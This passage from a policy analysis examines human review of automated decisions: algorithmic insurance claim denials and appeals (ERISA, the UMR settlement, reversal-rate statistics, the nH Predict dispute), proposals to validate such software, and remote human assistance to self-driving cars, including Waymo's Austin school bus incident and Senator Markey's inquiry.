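Plans can lose this advantage. In *Halo v. Yale Health Plan*, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that courts will generally review a denial afresh if the plan broke the claims rule. An exception covers plans whose procedures comply fully and whose mistake in the particular case was inadvertent and harmless. If a doctor denied a claim while clicking through a batch, the patient might similarly argue that nobody exercised any discretion, so the court has nothing to defer to. That argument would go further than the existing rulings, but it follows naturally from *Cogdell*'s requirement that the administrator effectively exercise its discretion.

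### The Labor Department's case against UMR

The US Department of Labor enforces ERISA and can sue on behalf of patients who never appealed. In 2023, it sued UMR, a UnitedHealth company that administers self-insured plans for employers. According to the department's *Complaint* (2023), UMR served at least 2,136 such plans, and many of them gave it authority to interpret their terms and make "final, binding determinations" on appeals.

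The first set of claims was for emergency care. The law requires plans to judge an emergency by what a sensible person with average medical knowledge would have feared when the symptoms appeared. For about 371 plans, the department alleged, UMR instead compared the hospital's final diagnosis codes with a list and denied any claim with no diagnosis code on that list. Someone who went to hospital with chest pain that turned out to be indigestion could be denied cover, because the list took no account of the pain. The denial notices said that the plan excluded the treatment, although the plans contained no such exclusion, so a patient who believed the notice would have seen little point in arguing about symptoms.

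The second set of claims was for urine drug tests. The department alleged that UMR denied all of them from August 2015 to August 2018, although the plans promised to cover medically necessary tests. UMR then began paying for tests done in emergency rooms and urgent care centres, after finding that 98% of its emergency-room denials were overturned on appeal. It kept denying the rest. If the allegation is right, the appeals changed the rule for some other patients, but this took three years and happened because UMR chose to act on them.

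The US Department of Labor and UMR settled after several days of talks with a mediator, according to the department's *Acting Secretary of Labor's Memorandum of Law* (2025). The department's power to sue on behalf of thousands of people gave UMR a reason to negotiate. A judge signed the consent order on 19 March 2025, according to Law360's *Consent Order Worth More Than $20M Resolves Suit Against TPA* (2025).

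The US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *Consent Order and Judgment* (2025) required payments of at least $20.25 million. Patients could receive $68.85 for each drug test, or up to $172.12 with proof of what they had paid. UMR had to reprocess the emergency claims for its current client plans without waiting for patients to ask. Patients in former client plans had to apply with receipts and could get up to $353.22 per claim. UMR admitted no wrongdoing but told the court it had stopped using both rules. It must give the department 60 days' notice before bringing either back.

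The settlement was a weaker deterrent than the headline figure suggests. The order let UMR charge the payments to its client plans, which is defensible because those plans had kept the money when UMR denied the claims. UMR itself had to cover the cost of running the scheme and a penalty equal to 10% of the drug-test payments. Some patients had also waited almost ten years.

### Oliva's proposal to test the software first

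Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, wants regulators to check coverage software before insurers use it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Algorithms Deny Humans Health Care* (2025), Oliva first argued that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could already do this by treating such software as a medical device. But some software is exempt if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An insurer might escape FDA oversight by adding a human reviewer, much as it can escape a ban on decisions made solely by AI.

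*An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) describes a plan that Oliva proposed in an article posted in May 2026. States would pass an Algorithm Validation Act and set up offices staffed by data scientists, biostatisticians, health researchers and civil rights lawyers. Vendors would have to prove that their software works before selling it, and the office would keep monitoring the results. Patients would get enough information to appeal and could sue over violations.

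Oliva's proposal regulates the software's vendor rather than the health plan, which Oliva hopes will keep ERISA from overriding it. ERISA would probably override a state law about how plans decide claims, because such a law relates to employee benefits. A general product law might survive, just as states can regulate pharmacies that serve people in ERISA plans. Oliva concedes that courts are unpredictable on this question, but argues that even if they ruled against the states on self-insured plans, the law would still cover Medicaid plans, Medicare Advantage, church and local government plans, and policies that employers buy from insurers.

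Medicare Advantage may not belong on that list. Federal Medicare law can itself override state law, and most of the claims against UnitedHealth in Minnesota failed for that reason. A rule aimed at software vendors might be more likely to survive than a patient's claim against a plan, but Oliva's fallback still seems less secure than it first appears. The Trump administration's push to override state AI laws adds another risk.

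Oliva answers the objection that testing will discourage innovation by arguing that the law has worked if a clinically unsound product becomes too expensive to sell. That seems right for unsound products, though testing would also raise costs for sound ones and could favour large vendors. A harder problem is that some of the worst conduct in the known cases did not involve software sold by a vendor. Cigna built PxDx itself, and UMR's emergency rule was a list of codes. The law would therefore have to cover tools that insurers build for themselves, however simple. It would also fail to address targets such as naviHealth's 1%, because even a validated prediction can do harm when managers punish staff for departing from it.

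### Property and motor insurance

ERISA does not restrict someone disputing a claim on a home or car policy. The cheapest step is to complain to the state insurance department, which asks the insurer to respond and checks whether it followed the law. Departments generally can't settle factual disputes, such as how a fire started, or award damages, but they can examine many claims together and ask for records of how an insurer tested its AI.

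Many property policies also provide for appraisal, which settles the amount of a loss. Each side chooses and pays an appraiser, the two appraisers choose an umpire, and any two of the three can set the amount. Suppose software prices a roof repair at $8,000, a builder quotes $14,000, and the panel settles on $13,000. The insurer must usually pay that amount, less any deductible, if the policy covers the damage. But the panel has no reason to ask why the software's figure was so low, and its decision doesn't raise the payment to a neighbour who accepted the same low estimate.

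A bad-faith lawsuit can challenge the software itself. Under ordinary contract law, an insurer that wrongly refuses to pay risks little more than having to pay later, so refusing is profitable if enough people give up. Bad-faith damages are meant to counter that incentive. Schwarcz cites a Connecticut case in which Travelers accused a homeowner of trying to burn down his house, although a fire official had found the blaze accidental. The state's highest court upheld a $1.5 million award, which included damages for emotional distress.

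In most states, a policyholder claiming bad faith must show that the insurer reached the wrong result, not just that its process was careless. Schwarcz wants courts to give the process more weight and to treat heavily automated denials without meaningful human review as strong evidence of bad faith. Home and motor insurers now use AI to estimate damage from photographs and to flag suspected fraud. They say that trained staff make the adverse decisions, but they disclose too little for outsiders to tell how often those staff simply approve the AI's output.

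Schwarcz acknowledges that the rule could raise premiums and that human review might make some decisions less accurate. No one has found a good test for meaningful review. A minimum time encourages reviewers to focus on how long they spend, and a low override rate could mean that the system is accurate or that reviewers defer to it too readily. Schwarcz thinks courts can start with the extreme cases and work out the rest gradually. That is plausible for 1.2-second reviews, but it would leave insurers and policyholders unsure for years whether most other reviews count as meaningful.

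The change would also make group lawsuits easier, because policyholders share the questions of whether an insurer sent a whole category of claims through one program and whether its staff could realistically disagree with it. Whether a particular roof was worth repairing, by contrast, differs from one homeowner to the next. In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, policyholders' lawyers at Cohen Ziffer advise clients to seek the data used to train claims software, because evidence that it optimises payouts may support a claim of bad faith. Clients may not get all they ask for, since the Minnesota order against UnitedHealth left out the source code and underlying data.

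### A British ombudsman and a European right

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service combines more of the five parts than any American reviewer of a single claim. It considers each complaint afresh, and it can award money for distress and inconvenience as well as the disputed benefit. The company cannot reject the decision, but the customer can reject it and sue. Companies fund the service through levies and case fees but do not choose who hears a complaint. Its main weakness is that each decision settles only one complaint. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, can separately make companies compensate whole groups of customers.

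The EU's right to human intervention, in Article 22 of the GDPR, covers automated decisions in many industries but gives the human reviewer little independence. The company appoints and pays the reviewer, who may simply confirm the decision. European data protection authorities have said in guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the result and should consider all the relevant data. Neither the article nor the guidance gives an outsider the power to replace the company's decision, so anyone still dissatisfied has to go to a regulator or a court.

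In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice widened the right under Article 22 of the GDPR. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a predicted length of stay might count as a decision when an insurer's doctors nearly always follow it. Insurers could then no longer avoid Article 22 just by having someone sign off on the prediction, but patients would still have to prove how heavily the doctors relied on it.

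### When one model refuses thousands of people

Suppose a faulty rule wrongly denies 10,000 claims worth $200 each. Reviewers decide each appeal afresh, their decisions bind the insurer, and they make no mistakes. If patients appeal 5% of the denials, the share Cigna expected for PxDx, all 500 appeals succeed and the insurer pays $100,000. It keeps the other $1.9 million because no one appealed the remaining 9,500 denials.

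Larger remedies could remove the insurer's profit from the rule. The insurer would break even if each successful appeal cost it another $3,800 in damages ($1.9 million ÷ 500). Courts can sometimes award that much under bad-faith law, but ERISA rules out such damages for employer plans, and they would not directly help patients who did not appeal. The reach of a reviewer's authority therefore matters most, especially in employer plans.

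Wider authority also makes a reviewer's mistakes more expensive. A reviewer who wrongly decides that one $200 test was necessary costs the plan $200, while the same mistake applied to 10,000 claims costs $2 million. One successful appeal should therefore be enough to start an inquiry into similar denials but not to reverse them all. Someone with access to the insurer's records would first have to examine a random sample of those denials, including cases that nobody appealed. That makes independence from the insurer the next most important part, because the insurer holds the records and would owe the money if the sample showed wrongful denials.

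ERISA's claims rule may already provide a basis for such inquiries. It requires plans to have safeguards to verify that, where appropriate, they apply their terms consistently to "similarly situated claimants". If a plan pays one patient because its list of codes was wrong, leaving the same error in place for everyone else it affects seems inconsistent. But the rule doesn't expressly require plans to reopen those cases, and an external reviewer can't order them to. The Labor Department could pursue the issue, but its case against UMR shows how long patients may wait if they depend on a federal lawsuit.

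## What appeal and reversal rates show

A reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers overturn. Insurers and regulators publish such rates. The rates exclude denials that nobody appealed, which are the great majority of denials in most of the published data, yet the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth treat one as an error rate.

### The main figures

Three analyses by KFF cover most of the national data. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) uses insurers' reports to the federal government. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collects the 2025 rates that large insurers had to post on their websites. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills for care already given under Affordable Care Act Marketplace plans, which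 people buy for themselves.

Two other studies look at independent reviewers. In a research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Joseph Dov Bruch of the University of Chicago and colleagues analysed New York's external reviews. Clark (2026) describes the letter in *Huge Rates of Insurance Denials Get Overturned by Independent Review Experts*. In *Can I Stay, or Must I Go Now?*, Deardorff, Tominaga and colleagues (2026) followed patients who appealed their discharge from one nursing facility in northern California.

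| Decisions | Share appealed | Share of appeals reversed | Who decides the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2024 (4.1 million denials) | 11.5% | 80.7%, in whole or part | Insurer |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2025, largest insurers | Not published | 67% | Insurer; may include outside reviews |
| Medicaid managed care prior authorisation, 2025, largest insurers | Not published | 47% | Insurer; may include outside reviews |
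| Marketplace prior authorisation, 2025, largest insurers | Not published | 43% | Insurer; may include outside reviews |
| Marketplace in-network claims, 2024 (about 85 million denials) | About 0.3% | 34% | Insurer |
| New York external reviews, 2019–2025 (51,394 cases) | Unknown | 46.7% | Outside organisation |
| Discharges from one nursing facility, 2024–2025 | 47 patients in 453 admissions | 11 of the 47 patients won | Outside organisation |

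The drop in Medicare Advantage's reversal rate from 80.7% to 67% may not be a real change. The 2025 figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by the number of members instead of the number of appeals.

A high reversal rate can also mean that the appeal works well. In Medicare Advantage, an independent reviewer automatically examines denials that plans uphold on appeal. The federal health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages plans to check their denials closely at the first appeal. KFF notes that this may help explain why Medicare Advantage plans reverse more than other insurers do.

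In New York, the reversal rate rose from 38% in 2019 to 52.5% in 2025. Reviewers overturned 78.4% of home care denials but 45.1% of cancer denials. Insurers' reversal rates ranged from about 36% at MetroPlus to 85% at Centers Plan for Healthy Living, according to Healthcare Dive. Annual cases rose from 4,128 to 9,805, but the data begin on 31 May 2019, so the first figure probably covers only seven months.

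The rate could be rising because denials have become worse, because appeals are better prepared, or because more appeals concern the kinds of care that reviewers usually approve. Ayesha Rahim, one of the study's authors, told Clark that the researchers could not tell such explanations apart without a comparison group.

Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review* reports a similar overall rate from a study of four states, where reviewers overturned 46% of 51,236 denials between 2019 and 2023. The study is weak confirmation because nearly two-thirds of its cases came from New York. The rate can be much lower for a single type of care. UCSF's *Insurance Appeals* reports that independent reviewers in the same four states overturned nearly a third of denials of genetic tests for cancer.

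In the Marketplace data, patients appealed about three denials in every thousand, but people report challenging denials far more often when surveyed. The Commonwealth Fund surveyed 4,589 privately insured adults between July and October 2025 for *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*. Of these, 21% said an insurer had refused care a doctor recommended for them or a family member in the past year, and about half of that group said they had challenged the refusal.

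The two figures count different things. The survey asked people about refusals they remembered, while the Marketplace data count claims, including duplicates and claims with missing information that a patient may never hear about. Some respondents may also have counted a phone call as an appeal. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only one in ten insured adults who had problems with their insurance said they had filed a formal appeal.

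### Who appeals, and what changes on appeal

Whether a denial is appealed often depends on things other than whether the patient needed the care, so the denials left alone may not be mostly sound. Many people told the Commonwealth Fund that they did not appeal because they thought it would make no difference, doubted they had the right to appeal, or did not know whom to contact. Doctors often lack the staff and time to file appeals, according to the American Medical Association's *Over 80% of prior auth appeals succeed. Why aren't there more?* In a study of 51,299 denied claims reported by Medical Economics (2025), low-income patients were the least likely to have a denial contested.

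Jackie Martin, one of the patients in the UnitedHealth case, broke his back in a fall in April 2023. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, he won two appeals in May against notices ending his nursing care. When another notice arrived, he did not appeal because he expected another denial even if he won. He went home and died four days later. That last denial would appear in the statistics as unchallenged, although an independent reviewer had twice found that he needed more care.

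Some people must also skip appeals because they correctly expect to lose. Unappealed denials could therefore be wrong more or less often than appealed ones, and the reversal rate doesn't show which.

New documents also make the reversal rate harder to interpret. If an insurer refuses a request that lacks a therapist's report, then approves it once the report arrives, the refusal was reasonable given the file but wrong about the patient. Whether it counts as an error depends on the purpose of the count. Paperwork matters even more for bills. Incorrect billing by the provider or processing errors by the insurer caused about two in five of the 51,299 claim denials, according to the University of Massachusetts Amherst's *Low income patients experience greatest financial burden from health insurance claim denials*.

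Counting every denial instead of only the appealed ones does not solve this problem. *Variation in medical claim denials* follows claims from the first decision to the last. Medicare Advantage plans initially denied 10.5% of claims for professional services and later overturned 60.8% of those denials, which left 4.1% of claims denied. Commercial insurers initially denied 7.8% and overturned 46.4% of those denials, which left 4.2%. The reversal rates differ by 14 percentage points, but the final denial rates were almost the same. The reversal rates also do not distinguish a corrected billing code from a corrected medical judgement.

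Finally, the person who decides the appeal can be wrong. Bruch and colleagues assumed that every reversal was correct. In Nick van Terheyden's case, a second Cigna doctor upheld a denial that an outside reviewer later overturned.

At the California nursing facility, 10 of the 36 patients who lost their final appeal were back in hospital within 30 days, compared with none of the 11 who won. This is weak evidence that reviewers wrongly upheld some discharges, because the groups are tiny and two of the patients who won died within the same period. Deardorff and colleagues think many of the patients needed help with meals, housekeeping and personal care, which Medicare's nursing benefit does not cover. If so, a reviewer could correctly reject an appeal even though the patient was not safe at home.

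### How many denials could be wrong

The Medicare Advantage figures for 2024 are the newest that include both an appeal rate and a reversal rate. Of every 1,000 denials:

- patients or their doctors appealed 115, of which insurers reversed 93 and upheld 22;
- nobody appealed the other 885.

Assume for now that every appeal reached the right answer. If all 885 untested denials were correct, 93 of the 1,000 were wrong, or about 9%. If all 885 were wrong, the total is 978, or about 98%. In general, where a is the share of denials appealed, r is the reversal rate and u is the unknown share of unappealed denials that are wrong:

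share of all denials that are wrong = a × r + (1 − a) × u

Setting u to 0 and then to 1 gives the lowest and highest possible values.

| Denials | Share appealed | Reversal rate | Lowest share wrong | Highest share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2025, if the appeal rate did not change | 11.5% | 67% | 7.7% | 96.2% |
| Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
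| Marketplace claims, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

Kaiser had both the lowest reversal rate and the lowest appeal rate of the large Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, so its low reversal rate is almost no evidence that its denials were careful.

Mistakes on appeal hardly affect these ranges. If one in ten of the reversals and one in ten of the upheld denials in the first row were mistaken, the range would become 8.6% to 97.1%. The overall share of wrong denials depends much more on u, the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If u were 20%, the overall share would be 27%, and if u were 60%, it would be 62%.

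The range narrows if we assume that unappealed denials are wrong no more often than appealed ones. The share of all denials that are wrong then cannot exceed the reversal rate, so for 2024 it lies between 9.3% and 80.7%. The assumption seems plausible on average, since people with hopeless cases have less reason to appeal. But it fails if the patients least able to appeal are also the ones insurers most often refuse wrongly.

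### The 90% claim against UnitedHealth

The families suing UnitedHealth allege that the company knows nH Predict, its tool for estimating nursing stays, has a 90% error rate. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* supports this by alleging that internal appeals or administrative law judges reverse over 90% of denials. It alleges this reversal rate "upon information and belief", the usual wording when lawyers believe something they cannot yet prove. UnitedHealth Group denies the allegation and says the figure appears to describe Medicare Advantage plans in general, including other companies'.

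Even if the figure is accurate and specific to UnitedHealth, it does not support the conclusion. The families also say in their complaint that patients appeal roughly 0.2% of denials. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals, 180 reversals and 99,800 denials that nobody appealed. These numbers fit any error rate from 0.18% to 99.98%. The 0.2% comes from Marketplace plans in 2021, but using the Medicare Advantage appeal rate of 11.5% still leaves a range from about 10% to 99%.

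The complaint also weakens its own figure by alleging that when a case reaches an administrative law judge, UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay so that no higher body will examine its practices. If that is true, many reversals at this level came from the company giving up rather than from a judge finding that the patient needed care.

The families' own appeals succeeded much less than 90% of the time. The complaint gives clear outcomes for 14 first-level appeals by the named patients, who won seven and lost seven. The success rate was also well below 90% at the California nursing facility, where 8 of the 27 Medicare Advantage patients who appealed won. Neither group is representative, and Deardorff and colleagues do not say which insurers or tools were involved. But both groups' appeals involved nursing care, where the plaintiffs say the tool caused harm.

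A reversal rate for denials would not measure the tool's accuracy, because nH Predict can also produce a bad estimate for someone whose care the insurer approves. Testing the tool would mean comparing its estimates with the care patients needed, whatever the insurer decided. The 90% claim is unproven, but these figures do not show that the tool is accurate either.

### Denials made with AI and without it

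Most published figures don't separate denials that began with software from other denials. Medicare Advantage insurers report totals for each government contract, without the type of service or the tools they used. The Marketplace data list reasons for denial, but "other" accounts for 36% of them and medical necessity for only 5%.

Insurers that rely heavily on software are also hard to compare with those that don't. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of Medicare Advantage requests in 2024, the highest rate among the large insurers, while Humana denied 5.8% and Elevance 4.2%. But UnitedHealth received only 1.0 request per member, compared with 2.2 at Humana and 3.0 at Elevance. All three therefore issued about 13 denials per 100 members. UnitedHealth's denial rate may be higher partly because it requires approval for fewer services and so receives fewer requests that are easy to approve.

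A bill before Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. Its effect would depend on what counts as using AI to decide a request. UnitedHealth Group, which says that physicians make every denial, might report that AI denied nothing. A more useful rule would require plans to report whether software had produced a recommendation or prediction before the decision, what it was, and whether the final decision matched it. Regulators could then compare cases without first settling who made the decision.

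### Reviewing a random sample

The missing number is u, the share of unappealed denials that are wrong. The direct way to estimate it is to have independent clinicians review a random sample of those denials and decide each case again. Because the sample is random, it does not matter which patients had the energy, money or knowledge to appeal.

Suppose reviewers examine 400 unappealed Medicare Advantage denials and find that 120 of them, or 30%, were wrong, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Combined with the 2024 appeal figures, this would put the overall share of wrong denials at about 36%, with a range from 32% to 40%. Without the review, the range would be 88 percentage points wide.

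The reviewers should not see the insurer's decision or the software's output, since either could influence them. The sample should also include some approved requests, or the reviewers will know that every file is a denial. They should see only what was known on the day of the decision, because learning that a patient later fell at home would make almost any refusal look careless.

The reviewers then judge each case twice, first on the file exactly as the insurer had it, and again with any records that existed at the time but never reached the insurer. If a denial looks right the first time but wrong the second, the likely remedy is better document collection. If it looks wrong both times, the insurer misjudged evidence it already had.

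Reviewers will make mistakes here too, and those mistakes matter more than in the earlier calculation. If the clinicians misjudged one file in ten in each direction, a measured share of 30% would mean a true share of 25%. Giving some files to two reviewers would show how often they disagree, although both could make the same mistake.

To learn about AI, the researchers would sample separately from denials that software had recommended and from those it had not. A higher error rate in one group would show where patients face more wrongful denials, but it would not prove that the software caused them, because insurers may use it on different kinds of cases. Only the insurer has the list of unappealed denials needed to draw either sample, so an outsider would need its cooperation or a legal order.

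## Remote human advice to self-driving cars in traffic

A remote assistant usually answers a car's request within seconds, using only the request and the car's camera images, whereas an insurance reviewer can send for missing records and take days to decide.

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven American companies how their remote staff work. One reply, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), compares the remote staff of Aurora, a driverless truck company, to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers because those dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish, while its agents answer single requests from whichever car sends one next.

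### How a request works

The ADS can request advice from a person, but it makes the decision itself. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that the ADS may request advice even when it could confidently proceed. Waymo's system then finds an available agent whom the company has certified for that type of question. In the vast majority of cases, the ADS resolves the question before anyone answers. Otherwise, the agent replies and returns to the pool.

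The automated driving system can reject the advice or wait before acting on it. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a route around an obstacle, but the car detected a cyclist about to cross that route and waited until the road was clear.

Remote staff at other companies can also approve cars' decisions. Motional's agents can approve or replace a plan the car proposes. May Mobility's agents can approve driving choices that the car isn't allowed to make on its own.

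A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors, as Waymo's did with the cyclist. It is much less able to check a factual answer, such as what a signal means, because it asked the question when it was unsure. Its ability to reject advice therefore protects people better against a bad route than against a wrong answer.

### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla gives its remote staff more power. According to Tesla's letter, they can change the car's path or destination, reboot its systems and move it a short distance forwards or backwards. If everything else fails, they can drive it. They may take over only when the car's speed is 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says remote driving lets it move a car stuck in a bad place without waiting for someone to reach it.

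This would be remote driving under California's definitions, and it is also a true override. The speed limit makes mistakes less harmful but does not prevent them. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that a remote operator in Houston took over a Tesla that had stopped on a dead-end road, drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla had reported two earlier incidents involving remote intervention. It does not publish how often its staff take over, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate.

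Waymo has also built a tool that comes close to remote driving. It lets a specially trained agent prompt a car stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

### The wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus from the opposite direction on an undivided road. According to the NTSB, it was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which had its red lights flashing. Three cars then passed the bus on the bus's side of the road, and a fourth passed in the lane beside the Waymo. A remote agent then answered "No" to the car's prompt, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The Waymo drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed.

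| Moment | Authority of the ADS | Authority of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The car approaches the bus | Decides to stop | None; nobody has asked for help |
| The car waits | Can stay or go | Can answer the question |
| The agent answers "No" | Can accept or reject the answer | Supplies the fact, but cannot make the car move |
| The car passes the bus | Can still brake | None, unless the car asks again |

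The ADS made the final decision, but the agent's answer appears to have determined it. The car had stopped because it might be facing a bus with active signals, and the agent's "No" removed that reason to wait. Waymo says its software refuses unsafe paths, but the software may have assessed the path past the bus as clear. The law requires drivers to wait even when the road is clear, because a child may step into it. Waymo has not published how its software weighs an agent's answer against its own estimate, so this explanation is an inference.

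The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the agent said "No". The question combined two facts, so the agent could have thought either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its lights were off. Four drivers had just gone past, which may have made the scene look like ordinary traffic. Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which could discourage a second look. There is no public evidence that any of these things affected this agent.

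### The recall and the federal investigations

Waymo had already recalled its software because its cars passed stopped school buses, but a different fault caused that problem. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its first investigation on 17 October 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off.

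In a 24 November email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the head of NHTSA's defects office cited 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented (Topka, 2025). The district had asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, according to *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, a commentary by Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years.

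NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of the fault. The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that it deployed widely in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and those cars drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December.

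The Austin car passed the bus about eight weeks after the repair. The software stopped the car and requested human advice, but the person wrongly answered that the bus had no active signals. The repair made cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way, which would not help a car acting on that answer.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA is separately investigating a Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the regulator has not published the total number of school bus incidents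 and that opening a query is not a finding against the company.

Without that total, it is hard to tell how well the repair worked. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while the query came almost a year after the repair, so most incidents could have happened after the repair even if they had become much rarer. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That would be encouraging, but citations depend on someone noticing the violation, and Koopman points out that the Austin reports came mainly from cameras on the buses, which many districts may not have.

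The NTSB, which can recommend changes but not order them, is investigating the Austin incidents separately. Koopman expected its full report to take 12 to 24 months. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* quotes Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, as confident that the company's cars are better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that they may be ten times worse. An agreed count of violations per encounter with a stopped bus would be better evidence than either statement.

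The investigators also need to find out how many of the later incidents involved a remote agent's answer. If most did, Waymo should change the questions its cars send, the training it gives agents, or how much the software relies on their answers. If few did, the driving software itself still has a fault.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

None of the seven companies disclosed how often people help their vehicles, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. The report also compares where these staff work and how long information takes to travel between them and the vehicles.

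| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140; worst case 500 | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 back to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed | Yes, up to 10 mph |
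| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 | No |

Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its software because the cars resolve most questions themselves. That is a fair point, but Markey had also asked how often a person's input changes the car's plan, which would show much more about how far the cars depend on people. Waymo withheld that figure too, as a trade secret. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. These are shares, so they do not show whether the total number of interactions fell.

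About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence does not prove knowledge of American road rules. Waymo replies that it trains these agents on the road rules of the places where its cars drive, retrains them every six months and keeps the most complex work in the United States. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, reviewed the programme in 2025 and found that it followed industry guidance. None of the other six companies uses staff overseas. A few of Motional's agents have no licence because of physical disabilities.

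The office asks whether the agent in the Austin case held an American licence and whether a slow connection caused the mistake. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain it. A split-second delay is also an unlikely cause, because the car was standing still and four other vehicles passed the bus before the agent answered. Delay matters far more when a person is steering remotely. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and says no study has found a corresponding limit for remote assistance.

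The report's doubts about the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice are better supported. Nuro, for example, says its system overrides inputs that could create a safety risk. The Austin car accepted a wrong answer that led it to break the law, which is a reason to test such claims by giving cars false facts as well as unsafe routes. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and is preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

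### One agent for every 43 cars

Waymo treats its ratio of agents to cars as confidential, but anyone can work it out from the figures it published in February 2026:

3,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 43 cars per agent

The fleet has since grown. St-Pierre reports that the 2,895 cars in the November query were nearly three-quarters of the cars Waymo owned, which implies a fleet of about 3,900. If the number of agents on duty had not changed, each would have had about 56 cars.

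One agent for every 43 cars may be enough if the cars rarely need help. If each request takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents could handle 8,400 requests an hour, or one from each of 3,000 cars every 21 minutes. This assumes that requests arrive evenly and that any agent can handle any of them. But Waymo certifies agents for particular tasks, and the 70 include the team that deals with collisions and the police.

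On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo said in a filing with California's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that cars wait until an agent has dealt with their request.

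These figures do not fully explain the backlog. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed an answer, agents would have received fewer than 11 requests a minute over those 11 hours. With 70 agents on duty, each could have spent more than six minutes on every request. The requests must have come in bursts, taken far longer than usual, or gone to a small group of qualified agents. Cars that got stuck may also have sent repeated requests, and these cars would not be counted in the 7,000 successful crossings. This is only a rough check, because the figure of 70 agents is from a later date and those agents also serve other cities.

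*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary by the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, suggests that poor management of the queue could have made the delays worse. Pictures from that day show some robotaxis blocking others. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may advise a car that cannot move because the car in front is still waiting for an answer. Smith also suggests that the cars may have rejected the advice they received. Waymo's account supports an overloaded queue but does not mention rejected advice.

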